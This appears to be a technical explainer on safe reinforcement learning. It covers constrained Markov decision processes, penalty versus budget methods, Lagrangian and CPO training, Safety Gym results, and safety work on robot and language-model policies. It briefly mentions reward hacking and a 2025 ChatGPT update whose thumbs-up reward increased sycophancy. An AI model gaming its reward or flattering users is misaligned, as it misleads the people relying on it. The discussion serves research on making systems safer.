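# Explicit safety costs and pre-aligned reference models in safe reinforcement learning

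## Where the definition of safety comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to avoid certain harms during training, after it, or both. Trial and error alone does not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, so designers have to define safety. They can write a formula that counts harm, use a model that already behaves well as a reference, or start from a controller that engineers have proved safe. These methods come partly from robotics and partly from work on language models, and one mathematical framework covers both.

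### States, actions and rewards

A warehouse robot carries boxes from shelves to a packing table while people walk the same aisles. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, its speed, the load on its arm, and the positions of people nearby. The robot takes an *action*, such as sending a command to its wheel motors, which leads to a new state that depends partly on chance because people move unpredictably. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. It is now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a in each state s a probability, written π(a|s).

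The *reward* is a single number that follows each action, say 1 when a box reaches the table and 0 otherwise. Adding up the rewards over a run gives the *return*. Where a run has no natural end, later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as a delivery now. Because outcomes are partly random, training aims to maximize the *expected return*, the average return over many possible runs. A problem with these parts is a Markov decision process if the state includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

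The robot's state includes the people in the aisles but its reward doesn't, so a policy that brushes past them to save two seconds a trip has a higher return. People are also at risk during training. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for studying the problem, with the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training begins and could hit somebody working nearby.

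A language model fits the same frame, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the transition appends that token to the text. The model already outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a policy, so training only has to adjust it. Within one response, the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens, since the environment contains nothing like the unpredictable pedestrians.

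*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formalises a version of this setting in which every token earns zero reward until the model produces the marker that ends its response, and the finished response then receives one score. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making such training more stable, describes an alternative in which the whole response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. Without discounting, the return is the same either way. Scored this way, a chat model's harm is a single number for the whole response, whereas a robot's harms can add up step by step, as with ten near misses in an hour.

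### One reward for two aims

The obvious way to make the warehouse robot careful is to put care into the reward: deduct points for each collision and let training find the best total. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safe control of high-dimensional systems, gives the general form of such penalty methods:

r_β(s, a) = r(s, a) − β · max(h(s), 0)

Here h(s) is positive when the state breaks the safety condition, and β sets the price of each unit of violation.

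OpenAI illustrated the weakness of a fixed penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving earns more than careful driving. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful driving completes 5 trips an hour without a collision, and reckless driving completes 9 with one collision. At $10 a trip and $20 a collision, careful driving earns $50 an hour and reckless driving earns $70. Raising the fine to $50 makes careful driving the better policy, because reckless driving then earns only $40. But if the pay per trip doubles while the fine stays at $50, careful driving earns $100 and reckless driving earns $130, so the dangerous policy is best again.

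A very large fine can make staying parked the best policy. If even careful driving leads to one collision in 1,000 hours, a fine of 100,000 dollars costs the careful driver an average of 100 dollars an hour, which is more than the 50 dollars an hour that careful driving earned at the original pay.

The fine sets how many trips make up for a collision, but not how many collisions are acceptable. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) bases much of its case against fixed penalties on this point. It warns that a language model that must give no unsafe responses may end up giving a few for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade in the training problem. Finding a suitable penalty weight also takes trial and error. In one of the paper's examples, a search took seven full training runs to get a network close enough to the required sparsity, which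 was half of its weights at zero.

For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.5. The right answer is x = π/6, where sin(x) = 0.5. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x). Every c below 1 then gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two extremes tie. This one-variable example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Ramirez and colleagues object to penalties only for non-negotiable requirements. When safety is one preference among several, the designer wants to trade it off against the others.

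Designers can also multiply scores for helpfulness and safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5, which is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with the safety policy. A response that severely violates the policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Adding the scores instead would let helpfulness offset a severe violation. Under multiplication, helpfulness can still offset a milder one. For example, a response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.8 receives a reward of 0.72, while a fully compliant response with helpfulness 0.6 receives 0.6.

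In a controlled comparison, this training gave safer responses than refusal training on dual-use prompts (requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses) and similarly safe responses on plainly malicious ones. A mixed reward can evidently work well, but Yuan and colleagues didn't compare it with a separate limit on harm, so their result doesn't show which of the two would do better.

The balance inside a mixed reward can also shift by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

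### Changing a model that already exists

Developers of language models usually start with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no safety or instruction training. They then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, a stage called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning can add safe behaviour, but further fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can erode that behaviour, so researchers want ways to measure and limit what an update changes.

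A neural network stores what it has learned in *weight matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by its matrix W and passes the result on. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update has about 16.8 million entries.

Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*), a technique from 2021, greatly reduces the number of values trained for the update. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 8, for instance) and A (8 × 4,096), whose product BA serves as the update. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the full count. The 8 is the *rank*, the number of independent directions that the update can use. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the product is also zero and the fine-tuned model is initially identical to the original. A low rank restricts the directions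 of a change but not its size, so a rank-8 update can still alter behaviour a great deal.

*Singular value decomposition* finds the directions that matter most in a matrix. Any matrix turns its inputs, stretches them by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and turns them again. The decomposition lists those directions in order of stretch, and the amounts of stretch are the singular values. If a matrix stretches one direction by 5 and another by 0.1, dropping the weaker direction leaves a simpler, rank-one matrix that does nearly the same thing.

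A researcher can run this procedure on the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. The top few directions account for the largest part of the change, and the researcher may propose them as a *safety subspace*, a set of directions that is supposed to be responsible for the model's safe behaviour. But the procedure ranks directions only by size, so experiments are needed to test whether the largest ones are also the ones that matter for safety.

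Given a subspace, *projection* splits any update into a part inside it and a part outside it. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, projecting the update onto the subspace keeps (3, 0), and projecting the subspace out keeps (0, 4). The two parts are perpendicular and add up to the original update. The operation is the same for a real update, which has millions of entries. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, the part of an update v inside the subspace is UUᵀv, and the part outside is v − UUᵀv.

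Both operations are useful in safety work. Training should keep (3, 0) if the subspace contains the changes that are safe to make, and (0, 4) if it contains existing safe behaviour that training must leave alone. The arithmetic doesn't show which case applies, and if the axis is badly chosen, the projection will discard the wrong part.

It is also possible to ignore the weights and compare what two models do. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, typically the current policy π from a reference policy π_ref in the same state:

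KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], summed over the actions a

The KL divergence of π from the reference is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows as π puts more probability on actions that were unlikely under the reference. Suppose the reference refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.9 and answers it with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned policy π does each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence is then 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.37, so unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence depends on the order in which the policies are compared.

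Reinforcement learning of language models commonly includes a KL constraint against a reference policy. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the constraint is meant to prevent degenerate solutions, such as text that scores well on the reward but is otherwise worthless. It can also preserve safe behaviour, but only if the reference policy already behaves safely. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so the figure of 0.51 would be the same whether the prompt asked how to make a bomb or how to bake bread.

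### Costs, reference models and backup controllers

In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (December 2025), Cao, Borrelli and Joa proposed a way of training controllers for physical systems that they say works "without explicit constraint costs or an aligned reference model". Two established families of methods take their definition of safety from these sources, one from explicit costs and the other from a reference model. Doing without both raises the question of what a learner must be given to train safely.

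In a *constrained Markov decision process*, designers assign a separate cost to harm, and the policy maximises expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost within a budget. Methods such as Safe LoRA depend on an aligned reference model. They derive a safety subspace from a model already trained to behave safely, then project later LoRA updates towards that subspace. Cao and colleagues instead start from a *backup controller*, a simple and cautious policy certified safe in a stated region. They add a neural network whose output is initially zero and correct each update to that network so that measured safety metrics stay within their limits.

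## Safety as a budget on expected cost

In OpenAI's self-driving example, a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, the number of collisions depends on how much each trip pays. Researchers who favour explicit costs would rather limit collisions directly. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate before training, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

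Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the fullest case for this approach in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym. They propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration, and argue that designers should specify what a system must avoid separately from what it should achieve. Safety engineers already work this way, since making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A penalty weight is a poor way to state such a requirement, because nobody can work out the right weight from a desired level of safety and check it before training. A budget states the requirement directly. If each collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 per trip allows an average of one collision in 100 trips, which an inspector can check against the car's records.

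Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separate costs will transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both. Another reason they think a limit suits safety requirements is that, past some point, reducing the measured hazard further no longer makes the system usefully safer. That is plausible for a minimum distance from machinery but less so for injuries, since each one avoided matters.

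Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) say in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the separation prevents reward hacking, which they describe as exploiting the reward function to perform well while behaving harmfully. The separation can prevent this only for harms that the cost function measures.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work uses the theory that Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has the states, actions, transitions and reward r of an ordinary one, plus cost functions c₁, …, c_k with budgets d₁, …, d_k. The problem is to find the policy π that

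maximises J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_i(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_i(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to k

Each sum runs over the time steps t. E is the average over starting states, chance events and the policy's random choices.

The discount factor γ makes the budget harder to interpret. At γ = 0.99, a constant cost of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over an infinite run, and later collisions count less against the budget than earlier ones. Ray and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by summing undiscounted costs over finite episodes.

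The definition determines which policies are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself provide a way to keep costs within the budget while the system is still learning.

### Solving it as a linear programme

Altman's book shows how to turn this problem into a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables describe how often the policy does each thing. For each state s and action a, the *occupancy measure* is

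x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The quantity x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ in its definition makes the shares add up to 1. Expected reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), summed over all states and actions, and each expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in x, although they are complicated functions of the policy.

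The shares can't take arbitrary values, because a robot can only act in an aisle that it has reached. For every state s, they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The first sum runs over actions and the second over all state–action pairs. The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side accounts for starting in s, which has probability ρ₀(s), and for moving there from some state s′. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

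Standard solvers handle such programmes efficiently when the list of states is short. But ten sensor readings, each rounded to 100 levels, already give 10²⁰ states. Researchers therefore usually turn to the *Lagrangian*, which puts a price on each cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0

Once the Lagrange multipliers λ_i are fixed, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − Σ λ_i c_i and requires no list of states.

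### Fast or slow

Suppose a robot makes a single decision. Acting fast gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, while acting slowly gives a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The budget on expected cost is 1. With only one state, the occupancy measure is just the probabilities of the two actions, p for acting fast and 1 − p for acting slowly. The expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and the expected cost is 4p, so the linear programme is to maximise 4 + 6p subject to 4p ≤ 1. Expected reward grows with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget by acting fast 25% of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5.

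The Lagrangian for the same problem is

L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(4p − 1) = 4 + λ + (6 − 4λ)p

If λ is below 1.5, the factor 6 − 4λ is positive, so L is highest at p = 1, where it equals 10 − 3λ. If λ is above 1.5, L is highest at p = 0, where it equals 4 + λ. For any λ, no policy within the budget can earn more than this maximum. The tightest bound is 5.5, at λ = 1.5, and the best policy within the budget earns this amount.

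The multiplier of 1.5 is also the reward gained per unit of added budget, for small increases. Raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 allows p = 0.275 and increases the reward by 0.15, to 5.65.

Using a fixed penalty instead doesn't reliably produce this policy. At a penalty of 1.4 per unit of cost, acting fast scores 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and acting slowly scores 4, so the trained policy always acts fast and incurs four times the budgeted cost. At 1.6, acting fast scores 3.6, so the policy always acts slowly and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 1.5, both actions score 4, so every value of p is equally good and training could produce any of them, including always acting fast.

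A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have no optimal deterministic policy, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay on Altman's theory, concludes that a CMDP can't in general be rewritten as an ordinary problem with the same states and actions. This counts against a strong reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that a single reward signal can express all goals and purposes.

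*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in the region between them. A policy that moves at random between the permitted options solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three regions' rewards ensures that training finds such a policy.

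Their solution is to keep adjusting the multiplier λ after training, while the system is in use. In a repeated version of the fast-or-slow problem, each fast decision goes over budget by 3 and raises λ by three steps, while each slow decision stays under budget by 1 and lowers λ by one step. The system acts fast when λ is below 1.5 and slowly when λ is above 1.5, so it settles into one fast decision for every three slow ones. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages of such a system meet the constraints with probability one, and its reward is close to the best possible if the steps are small.

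A deliberately random policy can also be hard to explain or hold anyone accountable for, as the essay on the reward hypothesis notes for autonomous driving. But without randomness, the robot in the example has to act slowly every time, and its reward falls from 5.5 to 4. Checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

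### When the price gives the right answer

In the example, the lowest bound from the Lagrangian equals the best reward within the budget, a property called *strong duality* or a zero duality gap. It is the theoretical basis for replacing a constrained problem with a search for the right Lagrange multipliers. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, found no duality gap for certain processes with countably many states.

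*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this result for the continuous states and actions common in robotics. The result isn't obvious, because expected reward isn't a concave function of the policy. The proof uses occupancy measures. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy, whose expected reward and costs are the averages of those of the first two. Randomisation therefore fills the gaps between policies that would otherwise give the constrained problem and its dual different optimal values.

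The theorem requires bounded rewards and *Slater's condition*, which is that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Acting slowly meets this condition in the example because its cost of 0 is below the budget of 1. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough that some policy meets the constraints. If none does, λ has no value to converge to. Suppose acting slowly cost 2 instead of 0. The Lagrangian values of the two actions would be 10 − 3λ and 4 − λ. Both fall without limit as λ rises, so an algorithm would keep raising λ without ever bringing the policy within the budget.

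Neural networks can only approximate policies. Paternain and colleagues showed that the resulting loss is small if the network can imitate every policy closely, but an error of ε in the action probabilities can grow to ε/(1 − γ) in the occupancy measure, or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The guarantee also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a non-zero duality gap in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability and plans for the worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

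### What an average allows

The best policy in the fast-or-slow example has an expected cost of exactly 1 because one in four decisions costs 4 and the rest cost nothing. That may be acceptable if a cost of 4 stands for a bruise, but if it stands for a broken arm, few people would call the policy safe, even though it satisfies the constraint.

With repetition, the average cost gets closer to its expected value, but any particular run can still cost much more. If the robot makes four independent decisions in a run, the expected total cost is 4, but about 26% of runs include at least two fast decisions and so cost 8 or more.

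An average over starting states can also hide harm. The essay on the reward hypothesis gives a case with two states, left and right, in which a second reward must average at least 0. Starting on the right always yields 1. Starting on the left yields −1 if the policy moves right and 0 if it stays, but the main reward favours moving. When 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in two thirds of them. Runs that start on the left then average −0.67, but the 40% that start on the right bring the overall average to 0. A robot fleet could likewise meet its overall budget by acting very safely in one warehouse and dangerously in another.

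Defenders of explicit costs reply that designers can keep the cost function and constrain something other than its average. Ray and colleagues list three alternatives:

- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that total cost reaches a threshold: P(Σ cₜ ≥ C) ≤ δ.
- A constraint on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) limits the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.
- A *state-wise constraint* applies a separate limit in every state: the expected cost of the next action must be at most d wherever the system is.

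A designer can also set the ordinary budget to zero. With limits chosen for illustration, the constraints have these effects on the example:

| Constraint | Limit | Fast decisions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | at most 1 | 25% | 5.50 |
| Chance constraint | at most 5% chance of cost 4 or more | 5% | 4.30 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | average of at most 1 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| State-wise expected cost | at most 1 in each state | 25% | 5.50 |
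| Zero budget | exactly 0 | 0% | 4.00 |

The state-wise constraint changes nothing here because there is only one state. It would prevent the policy from trading expected cost between left and right starts, but it still averages cost over the policy's random choices.

Chance constraints don't limit how far a cost exceeds the threshold. If acting fast had a cost of 400 instead of 4, the chance constraint would still allow acting fast 5% of the time, but the CVaR constraint would allow it only 0.025% of the time.

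A zero budget gives the strictest guarantee, because when costs can't be negative, an average of zero means harm has probability zero. But if acting slowly had a cost of even 0.001, no policy would meet that budget. A zero budget also removes much of a budget's advantage over a fixed penalty, since in this example any penalty above 1.5 produces the same always-slow policy. The case for budgets is therefore strongest when some harm is tolerable and the designer can specify how much.

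Researchers were concerned about bad outcomes hidden by averages before deep reinforcement learning existed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) traces worst-case guarantees to 1994, risk-sensitive criteria to 2002 and limits on the probability of failure to 2005. Ray and colleagues reject methods that apply such measures to the reward, because doing so mixes task performance with safety again. For example, a robot with an erratic delivery rate isn't necessarily dangerous. There is still no simple guide to choosing among the alternatives, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have done little to explore how the formulations are related.

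### What the designer has to supply

All these formulations need a cost function that captures the harm. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* quotes a critic, Cook, who points out that a car told to avoid collisions could still drive two centimetres from other cars at all times. Safety Gym's default costs are similarly crude. They are 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a light touch counts as much as a hard impact. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues also combined each environment's safety requirements into one cost with one budget. In an environment with both danger zones and fragile vases, an agent can therefore offset more contact with the vases by spending less time in the danger zones.

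Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a system can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards, and they conjecture that separating the two makes the learning easier. Neither point helps if the people who define the cost overlook a harm.

Someone also has to justify the size of the budget. Safety Gym provides costs but leaves the limit to the human designer, and the mathematics is the same whether that limit comes from accident statistics or from a guess. A budget of 0.01 collisions per trip is easy to audit, but an audit doesn't show that this many collisions are acceptable.

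At least one policy must also meet the budget. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, a paper on the structure of optimal policies, starts from this assumption. With one cost and a fully known environment, a designer can check it by finding the policy with the lowest expected cost and comparing that cost with the budget. A robot that is still learning how its environment works can't run this check in advance.

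Finally, the learner has to observe the costs. Safety Gym's simulator reports every unsafe contact at the step when it happens, and the method of Wendl and colleagues needs similar information because it keeps a running total of cost during each run. A real warehouse may record a collision but miss a worker who hurt her back jumping out of the way. For a language model, the cost usually comes from a grader that reads the response, so the total leaves out any harm the grader can't predict from the text.

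## Training a policy under a cost constraint

A robot that sees through a camera can't use Altman's linear programme, because it has too many possible states and learns the cost of an action only by taking it. Researchers therefore keep the reward, cost and budget of a CMDP but approach the solution gradually. They repeatedly run the policy, estimate its reward and cost, and change its weights slightly. The main algorithms differ in how they change the weights when the cost is over budget. They all learn about cost from runs that incur it, so none rules out harm during training.

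### Raising and lowering the price

Lagrangian methods alternate between improving the policy at the current price of cost and correcting that price. One round of training has five steps:

1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to get Ĵ, an estimate of the policy's expected cost.
3. Estimate each action's *advantage* A_r, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average from the same state. Estimate A_c in the same way for cost.
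4. Change the weights so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely.
5. Update the Lagrange multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ − d)), where α is a step size.

Step 4 often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. With a limit of 0.2, the training objective stops improving once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one. PPO combined with the Lagrangian method is known as PPO-Lagrangian.

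The cost tends to oscillate around the budget because λ is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the budget. At that point λ is higher than it needs to be, so the cost keeps falling and λ starts to come down. By the time λ reaches the right level, the cost is far below the budget.

An invented example shows the cycle. The budget is 25, and a price of 1 would hold the cost steady. Each policy update lowers the cost by 10 for every unit by which λ exceeds 1, and raises it at the same rate when λ is below 1. With α = 0.05 and a starting cost of 35, updating λ first in each round gives:

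| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Cost | 35.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 35.6 |

The nine costs average about 25, but four of the nine policies exceed the budget. In this example the cost keeps oscillating, and a smaller α only slows the oscillation. Control engineers damp such loops with a term that responds to the current error. If the penalty coefficient is λ + 0.05(Ĵ − 25) instead of λ, the same starting point gives costs of 25, 20, 20, 22.5 and 25, and the cost then stays within about 1.3 of the budget.

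Real training is noisier, since Ĵ is estimated from a limited sample and a network doesn't respond linearly to changes in λ. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) list oscillating multipliers among the well-known faults of Lagrangian training, but they didn't measure the oscillation. Even without noise, the method leads to violations during training. If λ starts at zero, the first policies learn from reward alone, and λ rises only after they exceed the cost limit.

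One variant, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), keeps the multiplier but updates the policy with a natural gradient step, which measures the size of an update by the change in action probabilities rather than in weights. Another, CRPO, has no multiplier. It takes a step that raises reward when the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, and a step that lowers cost otherwise. This removes the need to tune α, but a policy whose cost is near the budget will still tend to move above and below it. As Cao and colleagues point out, both methods control expected cost and typically don't keep individual runs safe during training.

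### Limiting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every policy within the budget during training, and not only the last one. The obstacle is that nobody knows the cost of a new policy before running it. An exact formula relates it to the cost of the old policy π:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A_c is the cost advantage under π, but the average is over the states that the new policy π′ would visit, and the available data come from π. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses the old policy's states instead. This is a good approximation if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO also limits the KL divergence between them. Each update from π_k looks for the policy π that

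maximises E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

These averages are over states visited by π_k and actions chosen by π. The first line is the *surrogate objective*, which approximates the true change in reward. The last line defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly the approximation can mislead. If an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

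J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound is loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If no single step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can't be above 100 for any policy at all, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005.

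If the first policy meets the constraints, a stricter version of the update guarantees that every later policy does too and that reward never falls. It raises the cost estimate by a safety margin that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and lowers the reward estimate by a similar term. Achiam and colleagues gave it up because its steps are too small to be practical when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

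In practice CPO approximates further. As *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes, it replaces the objective and the cost constraint with straight-line approximations around the current weights, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the weights, the problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_c(π_k) − d is the current excess over the budget, and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The proof covers none of these substitutions. A step that satisfies the straight-line constraint can break the real one if the cost curves upwards, and the true divergence can exceed δ. Sampling error adds to this. If the estimated cost is 24 when the true cost is 27 and the budget is 25, CPO will treat a policy that is already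 over the budget as having room to spare.

The bound also assumes that some policy in the trust region satisfies the cost constraint. Within the region, the largest possible cut in predicted cost is √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). When c is larger than this, CPO ignores reward for one update and takes a *recovery step*:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

CPO's recovery step is the change that lowers the predicted cost most. Suppose one update can cut the cost by at most 2, and the policy's cost is 30 against a budget of 25. Two recovery steps bring the cost to 28 and then 26, after which an ordinary update can bring it to 25. But the robot has to run the policies at 30, 28 and 26 to collect the data for each update, so CPO can exceed the budget during training.

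### Safety Gym and a 2025 rerun

Ray and colleagues compared these methods in 2019 using Safety Gym, where simulated robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards. Agents trained without a constraint earned high returns but broke the cost limits. The Lagrangian methods kept to the limits more consistently than CPO did, even though CPO was the method with a bound on the violation at each update. CPO's approximations are a plausible reason, since a Lagrangian method keeps raising the penalty on cost until the measured cost comes down, whatever caused the excess. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* still repeats the CPO paper's claim that CPO is generally better than primal-dual methods at enforcing constraints without a large loss of reward.

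Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, repeated the comparison on six Safety Gym tasks with a wheeled "car" and a simpler "point" robot. They used the limit Ray and colleagues recommended, a total cost of 25 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They trained each method three times per task, for 10 million steps each time. CPO and unconstrained PPO went well over the limit on all six tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to it. Zhang and Guo used the official implementations of these methods, so any fault in the CPO code could affect both studies.

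The limit itself allows many unsafe steps during training. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. A policy that exactly met the limit in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of 10 million. Those steps are harmless in a simulator, but a factory couldn't accept them if each were a contact with a worker.

PPO-Lagrangian also earned less reward than Zhang and Guo's method, which has no Lagrange multiplier. Their method estimates the episode's total cost, past and future, and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the estimate. With their settings, the weight is almost 1 for most of the budget, about 0.67 at an estimated cost of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. Going over the limit therefore turns a positive reward into a penalty, but it would also turn a negative reward into a bonus.

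Their method also starts with a looser limit, which falls from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps, because an agent that becomes cautious too early may never learn the task. When Zhang and Guo removed this schedule, reward was much lower early in training on one of the two tasks they checked, and lower and more erratic on the other. Staying within the lower limit from the start can therefore make the final policy worse, which is a problem for anyone who needs safety during training as well as after it.

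### Robots that follow written instructions

Recent work applies the same algorithms to much larger policies, including *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Costs are often physical predicates, which are conditions a simulator can check as true or false, such as whether the arm is touching an obstacle.

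In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated training such a model as a CMDP. They specified the safety requirements, deliberately provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour, trained the policy under cost constraints and then tested it in targeted scenarios. This design involves violations during training, so it needs a setting where they do no damage. The Safety-CHORES benchmark provides a simulated one, in which a mobile robot finds and fetches objects around hazards such as blind spots, fragile items and dangerous equipment.

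*SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of safety violations and a 3.85% gain in task performance. Tayal and Nambi later ran the method as a baseline and found that the reduction varied a lot between tasks. Its average cost per episode was 86% lower than an unconstrained model's in navigation (1.82 versus 13.2), but only 36% lower in fetching (8.98 versus 14.1).

*VLSA* (2025), which proposes a rival method called AEGIS, objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective. Nothing checks the trained robot's movements against physical limits while it works, so its safety depends on what the network outputs. AEGIS adds a filter that corrects unsafe movements before the arm makes them. The criticism fairly describes SafeVLA, but the tests below show that the filter has a drawback too.

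#### Collisions in a predicted video

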